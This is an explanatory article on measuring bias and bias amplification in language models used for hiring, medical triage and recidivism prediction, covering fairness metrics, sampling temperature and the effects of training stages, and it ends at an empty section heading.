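# Bias Amplification and Adversarial Inputs in Large Language Models Used for High-Stakes Decisions

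## Language models as one part of a human decision

A large language model is a computer model trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Employers use them to sort job applications, doctors use them to look up evidence or check a diagnosis, and researchers have tried using them to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These are high-stakes decisions, meaning they have serious effects on a person's life. In the usual design, the model is a decision component, which means its output goes to a person, or to a rule that a person wrote beforehand, for the final decision.

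Two failures count against using language models as one part of a human decision. The first is bias, a systematic difference in a model's outputs between social groups that the facts relevant to the task do not justify. Bias amplification occurs when the outputs show a stronger link between group and outcome than a stated baseline, which in the strict sense is the training data. The second is vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are texts crafted to make the model give an output it would not give to an honest version of the same case. Critics conclude that institutions should prefer an older kind of model that learns a single task from records of past cases.

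### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a payroll manager. She uploads a résumé and a cover letter and fills in a form. The employer's software extracts the text and sends it with the job description to a language model. The model returns a score, a rank or a recommendation such as "invite", perhaps with reasons. A recruiter sees the output next to the file and decides whether to interview her.

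Human review in that last step may be limited or missing. A recruiter with 400 applications may open only the 30 ranked highest and reject the other 370 on the ranking alone. According to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), AI filtering accounts for the vast majority of rejections. Surveys disagree on how often AI makes these decisions with little or no human review. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), 65% of employers said that AI rejects some candidates before any human review. In a Resume Genius survey covered by CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026), only 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. Both firms sell résumé services and they asked different questions, so neither figure deserves much weight.

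The form of the model's output also matters, because an employer can choose the cut-off for a score, whereas a recommendation already includes one. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes a decision-theory rule for setting the cut-off from clinical medicine: act when the probability exceeds harm / (harm + benefit). If overlooking a good applicant is five times as bad as wasting an interview, the employer should interview anyone whose chance of being good exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

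A language model that answers "invite" or "reject" applies such a cut-off without stating it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, inferred these hidden cut-offs for emergency triage. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They used the two answers to calculate what relative weight on a missed emergency would best explain the model's behaviour. The weights varied widely between models and changed with how much a model reasoned before answering.

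Yamin and colleagues started with a real service, ChatGPT Health, where the patient makes the final decision. In an earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the service caught about 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Yet Yamin and colleagues found that models given one emergency and one non-emergency assigned the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. These models included the one reportedly behind the service. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from an unstated, high threshold for sending people to hospital. The threshold doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, and the researchers could not reproduce the service's exact configuration.

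### Discriminative models

A discriminative model is trained on labelled past cases to output a class or a probability for one defined task. For the payroll job, the employer would choose a fixed set of fields, such as years of relevant experience and whether the applicant holds a payroll certificate. It would then collect past cases with recorded outcomes, such as whether each person it hired passed probation. Training finds the weights that make those outcomes most probable given the fields. The finished model estimates P(outcome | fields), the probability of the outcome given the field values.

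Logistic regression is the simplest common example. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, give it in one line:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·x + θ)))

Here x is the list of field values, β holds one weight per field, and θ is a constant. Suppose training produces a weight of 0.3 per year of experience, a weight of 1.2 for the certificate and a constant of −2.0. An applicant with four years and the certificate scores 0.3 × 4 + 1.2 − 2.0 = 0.4, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.60. Without the certificate, the same applicant's probability is 0.31. Gradient-boosted trees, another common type, replace the weighted sum with the combined output of many small decision trees, but also return a probability for one outcome.

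Only the chosen fields can affect the result, so a persuasive sentence in the cover letter has no effect unless someone has made a field for it. Among many applicants with a score of 0.60, about 60 in 100 should pass probation, and the employer can check whether they do. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. However, the model learns to predict only the outcome used as its label. If that outcome is "a recruiter invited this person", the model learns to imitate past recruiters, along with whatever prejudices they had.

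### Large language models and how to get a verdict from one

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in a huge body of text receive high probability, by minimising the sum of −log P(token | all earlier tokens). In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, human preferences and tasks with checkable results. A user then steers the model with a prompt, the text it is to continue or answer. The employer writes down what it wants and adds the résumé, without needing any labelled past cases.

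Language models can also use structured records once someone has turned them into text. Liu and colleagues turned 768 patient records, each with eight fields such as glucose and age, into short descriptions and asked four models to classify diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, did the same with court data. They described a defendant's age, charge and prior convictions in a prompt and asked for a "yes" or "no" answer on whether the person would commit another crime within two years.

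There are two ways to turn the model's response into a verdict. One is to stop before the model writes anything and compare the probabilities of the possible answers:

score = P("yes" | prompt) / (P("yes" | prompt) + P("no" | prompt))

If "yes" has probability 0.42 and "no" has 0.28, the score is 0.60. This is the same figure as in the logistic regression above, but here it measures how probable "yes" is relative to "no" as the model's next word. Finding out whether 60 in 100 such applicants would pass probation requires outcome data.

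The method's results also depend on details that the formula does not show. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space are different tokens, and the researcher has to decide which to count. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about images, describes a case in which the score used one spelling of each answer but the model produced a different one on all 9,000 questions. The choice of spelling raised the share of "yes" verdicts to 76% on one part of the test. The order of the options matters as well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the researchers asked every question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results. They also excluded from their main comparisons any condition in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the model's probability.

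The other way is to let the model write a reply and then read the answer from it. Mallari and colleagues chose this, partly because not every provider discloses token probabilities, and used a program to sort each reply into "yes", "no" or a refusal, which logistic regression cannot produce. Writing also lets the model reason before it answers, which can change the verdict. *Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same 27-billion-parameter model. On one set of newly written decision tasks, accuracy was 89.1% when the answer was read immediately and 96.9% when the model reasoned first and the majority of four attempts was used. The gap was widest for calculations with dates and numbers, where immediate answers were right 56 to 66% of the time and reasoned ones 98 to 100%. Résumés are full of dates, so a screening tool that skips reasoning to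 save money may get an applicant's years of experience wrong. Reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy on judging whether one statement follows from another.

The user can get a third figure by asking the model to write down a probability or rating. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had to use this method for the closed commercial models among the 30 systems it compared. Written numbers do not always match the internal ones. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), the correlation between the two ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. The same model can therefore give different verdicts on the same file, depending on how the employer reads the model's output. If an experiment finds bias in written recommendations, the result may not hold for a tool that uses token probabilities.

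### Two meanings of "generative"

In everyday use, a generative model is one that produces text or images, as a prompted language model does. The word has an older meaning in statistics, where a generative classifier models what the inputs of each class look like. For the payroll job, it would learn what the résumés of successful and unsuccessful employees look like. It would then choose the class y that maximises P(x | y) · P(y), where P(x | y) is how probable the new résumé x is in that class and P(y) is how common the class is.

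The résumé comes before the answer in a prompt, so a language model normally computes the probability of an answer given the résumé. This is P(y | x), the form used in logistic regression rather than in a generative classifier. Researchers can also build a true generative classifier from language-model parts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, placed a class token in front of each training text. To classify a new text, they ran the model once per class and chose the class that made the whole text most probable. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, also tested models with the label at the end, which need only one run, and called them "pseudo-generative". A prompted language model resembles these most closely, except that nobody has trained it on labelled cases of the task.

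The distinction matters because results about generative classifiers are easy to misapply. Ng and Jordan showed that, with plentiful training data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of its generative counterpart, naive Bayes, though naive Bayes may need far fewer examples to reach the error at which it levels off. On a set of online comments, Li and colleagues' generative classifier had lower overall accuracy than a standard discriminative one, but it was right 61.4% of the time for the worst-served group, compared with 53.3% for the discriminative one. An employer cannot infer from either finding how a prompted language model will treat applicants.

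A prompted language model differs from a discriminative model in how it learned to make its estimate. The discriminative model learned from recorded outcomes of one task, using fields that someone chose. The language model learned from general text, and every word in the file can affect its answer. This difference has begun to shrink. Companies now offer language models that return probabilities over a list of options without writing any text, for example through OpenAI's Decisions API, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained such models on thousands of labelled decisions of many kinds. These systems still accept free text and new questions, so crafted inputs remain a concern.

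### Where these models are already in use

Most surveys cover "AI" in general, which includes older software, so they give only an upper bound on the use of language models. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, found in December 2025 that 39% of organisations used AI in HR work and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common recruiting uses, along with writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews.

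In medicine, the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. Much of this use is only indirectly related to decisions about patients. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* (2026) reports that 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% for help with diagnosis. A summary can still influence treatment if the doctor relies on it.

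### The argument against language models

Mallari and colleagues concluded from their experiment on reoffending that language models "are not the right tools" for that task. They had tested three models of 2024, all since overtaken. The broader argument, which covers hiring, credit and medicine as well, has four premises:

1. Language models carry social biases and can strengthen them.
2. Text written for the purpose can change their verdicts.
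3. Human reviewers do not reliably catch either failure.
4. A discriminative model trained for the same task does better, or people can check it better.

Therefore, language models are the less trustworthy component of a high-stakes decision.

The first three premises are about language models and the people who review them. All three could be true and the conclusion still false, because a discriminative model might be just as biased, or a reviewer might defer to it just as readily. The conclusion therefore also depends on the fourth premise, which is that a discriminative model does better and that people can check it better. Testing the first part requires running both models on the same cases and comparing their errors, including the errors for each social group. Testing the second requires establishing what an auditor can find out about each model, and whether that leads to corrections.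 If the language model makes fewer mistakes but the logistic regression is easier to inspect, the choice between them depends on how much accuracy an institution should give up for easier inspection.

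## How bias and its amplification are measured

Several measures are commonly used to compare two models' errors for each social group, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. Amplification is harder to measure because it also requires a baseline, which differs among papers that use the term.

### Differences between groups

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for the payroll job, and 50 of the women and 80 of the men would do it well. A model recommends 40 women for interview, 35 of whom would do well, and 60 men, 56 of whom would do well. Later sections use these measures:

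- The statistical parity difference is the gap between the groups' selection rates. Here it is 40/200 − 60/200 = −0.10.
- The equal opportunity difference is the same gap among only those people who merit the favourable outcome. Here it is 35/50 − 56/80 = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.
- The four-fifths ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. Here it is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, and a ratio below 0.80 fails a rule of thumb in US employment law.

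The model selected the same share of suitable women as of suitable men, but its overall selection rate for women was two-thirds of the rate for men. Whether that gap is bias depends on whether the record of who would do well is accurate. If past managers rated women too harshly, some suitable women are recorded as unsuitable, and an equal opportunity difference of zero hides the harm to them. The statistical parity difference can be calculated without this record, but Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out in *Directional Bias Amplification* that even a perfectly accurate model fails a parity test when the true rates differ between groups.

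The ratio and the difference can also rank disparities differently. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point but give a ratio of 0.50, while rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points and give a ratio of 0.89. An employer that interviews very few of its applicants can therefore have a small parity difference and still fail the four-fifths test.

These measures do not show whether the model added to the bias in its data. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with a model that labels pictures of people as "painting" or "not painting". In their data, 30 of 40 women are painting and 10 of 40 men are. Suppose the model is right about every man. If it labels 34 women as painting, it has strengthened the link between women and painting, and if it labels 26, it has weakened it. Either way it makes four errors, so its accuracy for women is 90%.

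### The first measure of amplification

Research on bias amplification began with image labelling. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained discriminative models to name the activity or objects in a picture along with the gender of the person. For each activity or object o and gender g, they calculated a bias score:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of pictures in which o and g appear together, and the sum runs over both genders. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% in the model's predictions for new pictures. To get an overall figure, the researchers took every pair with a training score above one half, subtracted the training score from the score in the predictions, and averaged the results. The mean was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. For activities with a training score above 0.7, it was 0.072.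 Only 46% of activities showed any amplification.

Some amplification comes from asking a model for a single answer. Suppose 67% of cooks in the training data are women. If a picture doesn't reveal the cook's gender, "woman" is the guess most likely to be right, and a model that always makes this guess will label 100% of such cooks as women. A cut-off has the same effect in hiring. If a model gives every woman a probability of 0.45 and every man 0.55, and the employer invites everyone above 0.50, the ten-point gap leads the employer to invite every man and no women.

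Wang and Russakovsky found that the cut-off accounted for nearly all the amplification in the 2017 object predictions. The model labelled 75.6% of the pictures as showing a man, though only 71.2% did. When they moved the cut-off until the two shares matched, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification had lowered it only to 0.021.

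The 2017 metric also had faults. It counted an object as linked to men if men appeared in more than half of the pictures containing it, even though men appeared in about 71% of all pictures. Men were in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the metric counted ovens as linked to men. Because 56% is below 71%, ovens were actually linked to women. When the trained model strengthened the link to women, the metric recorded a 0.10 reduction in bias.

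Because the metric tracked only links above one half, it also scored similar errors differently. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another have a label. A model that wrongly removes the label from all ten in the second group scores 0.20. A model that wrongly gives it to the remaining ten in the first group scores only 0.033, although it also makes ten errors that strengthen the link.

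Finally, the metric could not show where an error came from. Men's share of the pictures labelled "keyboard" rose from 70% to 83% because the model too often labelled a person near a keyboard as a man. The same rise could suggest that the model was too quick to find keyboards near men, but it found too few keyboards in pictures of men.

### A directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement scores the two directions separately. For a set of groups A and a set of tasks T, such as labels to predict, it is:

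BiasAmp = 1/(|A| · |T|) × Σ [y · Δ + (1 − y) · (−Δ)]

y = 1 if P(a, t) > P(a) · P(t), and 0 otherwise

Δ = P(predicted t | a) − P(t | a), for the effect of group on task

Δ = P(predicted a | t) − P(a | t), for the effect of task on group

The formula sums over every pair of a group a and a task label t, then divides by the number of pairs, |A| · |T|, to give an average. y indicates whether the group and the label occur together more often in the data than they would by chance, and Δ is how much the model changes the rate. An increase counts as amplification if the original link is positive. If the link is negative, the formula reverses the sign of Δ so that a further decrease counts as amplification.

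In a group of 500 women and 500 men, 40% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A model labels 50% of the women and 15% of the men as nurses. Female nurses make up 0.20 of the group, more than the 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 expected if gender and occupation were independent, so y is 1 for women. Male nurses make up 0.10, which is less than 0.15, so y is 0 for men. Δ, the predicted rate minus the actual rate, is +0.10 for women and −0.05 for men. The sign of Δ is reversed for men because their y is 0, so the amplification is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075.

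Other formulas give different scores for the same model. The 2017 metric compares women's share of nurses in the data (200 of 300) with their share in the predictions (250 of 325), which gives 0.10. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns automated scoring of English language learners, subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the predictions, which gives 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

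A model can score zero and still be biased. If the model had labelled exactly 40% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses, it would have scored zero and kept the full 20-point gap. This is harmless if the labels record who is actually a nurse, but not if they record the decisions of prejudiced recruiters. Wang and Russakovsky found this pattern in COMPAS, a risk score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but at every realistic cut-off, the share of people wrongly classed as high-risk differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared.

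Small differences in these scores also mean little. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image classifier five times each, changing only the random starting point. The types ranked consistently by accuracy, but their amplification scores varied too much between runs to rank them. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported results without error bars.

### Later variants

An average can also conceal amplification, because increases and decreases cancel out. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) describes a model whose bias score rose by 0.61 for one attribute and fell by 0.60 for another, so the 2017 metric gave roughly zero. The paper's own metric averages the sizes of the changes regardless of sign, and it also covers combinations of attributes. In one set of photographs, "unloading" and "indoors" each occurred more often with men, but the two together occurred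 more often with women, who were unloading laundry or dishes. Similarly, checking each field of a résumé separately could miss a bias against a combination, such as part-time work and a career gap.

Ignoring signs has a cost, which Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, point out: the metric can no longer distinguish a model that strengthens a bias from one that weakens it. They measure predictability instead. They train one small model to predict the true labels from group membership, and another to predict the main model's output from group membership. If Q is how well each succeeds, the score is:

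(Q for the output − Q for the true labels) / (Q for the output + Q for the true labels)

The score lies between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to bias that a model introduces into unbiased data. A rise in Q from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) compares predictions with the true labels of the test cases rather than with the training data, so that a difference between the training and test data doesn't count as amplification.

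### When ordinary classifiers amplify

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) controlled the bias in a classification task to find out when models amplify it. They took standard sets of small images and randomly assigned each kind of object to a positive or negative class. They then created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, which made inversion a strong but imperfect clue to the class. They trained discriminative classifiers on these images and scored the classifiers with the directional metric.

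The classifiers did not amplify bias when inversion carried no information about the class. Between that point and a perfect correlation they did, usually more as the bias in the data grew. Amplification fell and then rose as model size increased. Small models amplified bias because they relied on the easiest clue, and the researchers suspect that large ones did because they could use the group as an extra clue to increase their confidence. Very small training sets produced little amplification, and beyond a certain size, adding more data reduced it. Overconfidence, meaning predicted probabilities higher than the actual accuracy, was only weakly related to amplification.

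The clearest finding is that the classifiers amplified bias when the group was easier to recognise than the class. In the first experiment, the group was whether an image was inverted, which was easy to see, and the class was the type of object. The classifiers amplified the bias most in early training, when they had learned little else. When the researchers swapped the group and the class, early training weakened the bias instead. They also blended two pictures, one showing the group and one the class, and varied how visible each was. The classifiers began to amplify the bias once the group was more visible than the class.

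Résumé screening seems to meet this condition, since a first name often reveals gender at once, while suitability for a job is hard to judge from a file. Applying the finding to résumés is an extrapolation, because Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers with two classes and two groups. The extrapolation would cover any model that reads the name, but the logistic regression for the payroll job does not receive it. The fields it does receive can still carry some information about gender.

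Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived similar effects mathematically for ridge regression. This method predicts a number from a weighted sum of the fields, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation. To vary the model's size, they passed the fields through a random layer of adjustable width, which makes a much simplified neural network. Their definition of amplification is a ratio:

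(error gap between groups under one shared model) / (error gap between groups under separate models)

A ratio above 1 means that training on both groups together widened the gap. The theory predicts this can happen even when the groups are the same size and no misleading clue links group to outcome. It happens mostly in models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Smaller models tend to narrow the gap.

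With a strong penalty or very short training, the ratio stays near 1 for models of any size. As the penalty weakens or training continues, the ratio rises in large models and falls in small ones, then levels off. When the number of weights is close to the number of examples, the ratio first falls below 1 and then rises above it. A developer may therefore be able to avoid amplification by adjusting the penalty or the stopping point, but has to search for the right setting on each model.

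This does not necessarily contradict Hall and colleagues, whose classifiers amplified bias most at the start of training. Their definition of amplification measures how strongly predictions depend on the group, while the theory's measures how much less accurate the model is for one group than for another. A longer training run could improve one and worsen the other.

Subramonian and colleagues also tested the theory on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and found that pooling groups can help the group with less accurate labels. They mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate models for the two colours had very different error rates, but a shared model did about equally well on both, because the cleaner red examples helped it with the green ones.

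### Three baselines for language models

All these experiments used models trained on labelled cases, which provide a natural baseline. A general-purpose language model has no such cases for most of the questions people ask it. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of filling the blank in "The [blank] went on a walk", where many words fit and no single word is correct. Researchers therefore have to choose a baseline, and papers on language models have used the training data, real-world statistics and human judgements.

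The choice can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had FitBERT, a model that fills in blanks, choose "he" or "she" for a range of occupations. They then scored the same answers against different baselines:

| Baseline | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | +0.137 |
| English Wikipedia, part of the training data | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.125 |

FitBERT linked gender to occupation slightly more strongly than Wikipedia does, though with a margin of error of 0.031 the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The link was weaker than in the actual workforce, so the score for that comparison is negative. That score is an average and doesn't rule out amplification in individual occupations. FitBERT favoured "he" overall, which increased the bias for some occupations and reduced it for others.

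Measuring how much bias a model added requires access to its training data. Few developers publish theirs, so much of this work relies on OLMo, a family of open models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted male and female words associated with 220 occupations in samples of OLMo's training text and in its output. Their amplification score is the average change in women's share between the training text and the output. This measures a shift in the overall level, which can occur without any change in the link between gender and occupation. If a model raised women's share by ten points for both nurses and mechanics, the score would be +0.10, but the gap between the two jobs would not change.

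Any model can be compared with real-world statistics, but the comparison can't show whether a deviation came from the data or from the training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that the newer OLMo 3 assumed workers were women more often than women's share of the US workforce would predict in all but the most male-dominated jobs, although mentions of those jobs in its fine-tuning data lean male. The paper treats the workforce figures as a reference point, not a target.

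Human judgements are usually ratings of how male or female an occupation seems. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with both these ratings and US labour statistics. The researchers asked each model for 75 stories about a person in each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name. The median share of men across occupations was below 20% in every model, compared with 47% in the labour statistics and 57% in the ratings. Yet the models largely kept the stereotyped order of jobs. When the researchers ranked the occupations from most male to most female, every model's ranking was closer to the human ratings than to the statistics.

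Other studies disagree about whether models' gender bias is closer to labour statistics or to human perceptions. Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked five models for one-word answers about the gender of people in various roles and found them closer to the statistics. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found four models from 2023 closer to perceptions, and concluded that the models exaggerated the bias beyond both baselines. They asked, for example, who was late in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The sentence is ambiguous, but the models pointed that out only 5% of the time and otherwise chose one person. Some of the exaggeration may come from choosing only one person, since a model that always picks the likelier person will pick the nurse every time.

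Some papers also use "amplification" to mean that a model shows more bias under one set of instructions than under another. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models showed more bias against African American Vernacular English when they compared two tweets of equivalent meaning directly than when they scored each one alone. An employer faces the same choice between ranking applicants against one another and scoring them separately.

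For hiring, the most informative human baseline would be the decisions recruiters make on the same files. Chen and colleagues and Kotek and colleagues both used ratings from a 2003 study of how people perceive occupations. Those ratings don't show whom a recruiter would have invited to interview.

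## How training can strengthen a skew in the data

A model that has learned the exact proportions in its training text can still produce output more skewed than that text, depending on how software chooses words from the model's probabilities. The stages of training can also increase, reduce or reverse a skew. Researchers have traced these changes mainly in small open models.

### Choosing a word from the probabilities

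Suppose that 70% of the relevant sentences in the training text call a manager "he" and 30% "she", and that the model has learned these figures as its probabilities for the next word. The user can usually set a temperature, T, which controls how strongly the software favours likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_T(he) = P(he)^(1/T) / (P(he)^(1/T) + P(she)^(1/T))

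At a temperature of 1, the output keeps the 70/30 split. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives "he" a probability of 84% and "she" 16%. A temperature of 0 usually means the software always picks the more likely word, which gives a 100/0 split.

The same arithmetic applies to verdicts. If a screening tool samples the word "invite" or "reject" for each applicant, the shares of men and women it invites change as follows:

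| Temperature | Men and women invited, first case | Men and women invited, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% and 45% | 20% and 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% and 40% | 5.9% and 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 73% and 27% | 0.1% and almost none |
| Always the likelier word | 100% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

In the first case, lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap from 10 points to 20. In the second, the gap shrinks to less than 5 points, but women's selection rate drops from half of men's to about a fifth. An employer can avoid the problem by using the probability itself as a score, but applying a cut-off afterwards may bring the problem back.

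The effect is less clear in longer texts. Thaler and colleagues generated text about 220 occupations at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7, and with two methods that discard unlikely words. These settings and the type of prompt had little practical effect on women's share of the output, explaining less than 3% of its variation. This doesn't rule out sharpening, because a temperature of 0.7 turns a 70/30 split into only 77/23, and sharpening raises women's share in some jobs while lowering it in others, so the changes partly cancel out.

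Gadhia and colleagues tried a wider range of temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.0, on a newer model that already tended to assume workers were women. Lower temperatures strengthened this tendency. They estimate that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 would multiply the odds that the model assumes a worker is a woman by about 2.6, an effect as large as that of some stages of training.

### Pretraining

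Next-word training gives a model no reason to exaggerate. If 70% of the sentences in some context continue with "he" and the model gives "he" a probability of q, its average loss is:

loss = −0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q, the model's probability, equals the true proportion of 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.61 at q = 0.70 and 0.67 at q = 0.84, so training pushes a model that exaggerates the skew back towards the true proportion. A real model can still miss that proportion if it has learned a context poorly or is given prompts that differ from its training text.

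Thaler and colleagues tested how closely OLMo 7B follows its training data, which consists of 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of text. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, and "homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. The researchers then had the model complete openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and classified each completion by its gendered words.

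Occupations with a higher share of women in Dolma also tended to have a higher share in the model's output, and this correlation was strong for every type of prompt and every sampling setting. But women were more under-represented in the output than in the data. Their share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower, and it fell in 21 of 22 sectors. The average distance from an even split between men and women rose from 25 points in the data to 35 in the output.

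Descriptions of this result differ because they refer to different quantities. Thaler and colleagues write in one place that the model "largely mirrors" the biases in its data and in another that it "significantly amplifies" them. The first description applies to the order of the jobs, and the second to women's overall share.

It is less clear whether the link between gender and occupation grew stronger. Women's share fell by 14.1 percentage points in installation and repair but by only 3.0 in administrative support, and it rose by 2.7 in cleaning. These changes are consistent with a stronger link. However, women's share also fell by 12.6 points among healthcare practitioners, where the data were split almost evenly between women and men.

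The difference in counting methods may account for part of the fall. The researchers counted gendered words within sentences in Dolma, but in the output they classified whole responses and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose that ten passages about plumbers each contain the same number of gendered words. Six mention only men, one mentions only women, and three mention both equally. Counting words gives women a share of 25%, but discarding the mixed passages lowers it to 1/7, or 14%.

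### Post-training reverses the direction

Thaler and colleagues also tested two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B. In the version trained on example answers, women's average share was 10.5 points above their share in Dolma. In the version further trained on preferences, it was 27.1 points above. In this final version, the share rose by 51.8 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10.0 in construction and 7.1 in installation and repair. Post-training more than made up for the fall in women's overall share, but it widened the gap between the life and social sciences and construction by about 42 points.

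The final version's average distance from an even split was 25 points, the same as Dolma's. A measure that ignores direction would therefore show no change, even though many jobs had switched from leaning male to leaning female.

In the example answers used for post-training, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. The preference data paired accepted answers with rejected ones, and the imbalance towards men was 12.8% among accepted answers and 20.4% among rejected ones. Preference training teaches a model the difference between the two, so data that lean male overall can still push it towards associating occupations with women. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it by changing the data.

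Gadhia and colleagues studied a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at four checkpoints, which are versions saved after successive training stages. The stages were pretraining (which produced the base model), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The researchers requested 19,200 short narratives about invented people in 15 occupations. Half of the narratives came from prompts that stated the person's gender, and half from prompts that did not.

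For the second half, another model inferred the gender from each finished narrative. Where the researchers could check its inference, it matched the stated gender in 90.5% of narratives. The odds that a narrative was about a woman rose at each stage. The last two columns below show these odds ratios as shares of women for two imaginary jobs, one where the base model assumes a woman half of the time and one where it does so 5% of the time.

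| After training on | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval | Share if the base model gave 50% | Share if the base model gave 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 11% |
| Preferences | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 13% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 14% |

The intervals overlap so much that only the rise over the base model is well established, and most of that rise came in the first stage. The calculation also fits a single odds ratio per stage for all 15 jobs, so it can't show whether the stereotypes grew stronger or weaker. But even a uniform change in the odds can widen the gap between jobs, as in the table, where the gap between the two imaginary jobs grows from 45 points to 62. The actual differences between occupations remained very large. The odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists,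 and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

The fine-tuning data do not explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the 2.1 million examples, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. These totals may be misleading, however, because a few stories about invented people could influence new stories more than many passages on other subjects.

The change of prompt could also explain some of the first increase. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person narrative to continue, while they asked the later versions to write about a person. Thaler and colleagues had to make a similar change. The change of prompt can't explain any further rise after the first stage, because the three later versions of OLMo 3 received the same instructions.

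Résumés often reveal gender, so the half of the experiment with stated genders is closer to screening. In that half, post-training made stories about men more varied in content by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. Stories about women became more varied by 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage, but after later stages their variety did not clearly differ from the base model's. The base model's stories about women had been slightly more varied than its stories about men, so post-training reversed that difference.

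The researchers also measured regard, meaning how favourably a text presents a person. The base model's text presented women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. Post-training lowered regard for both, but less for women. Regard varied far more by occupation than by gender, with teachers scoring 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics. None of these measures shows whom a model would recommend for a job.

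### How a small preference can have a large effect

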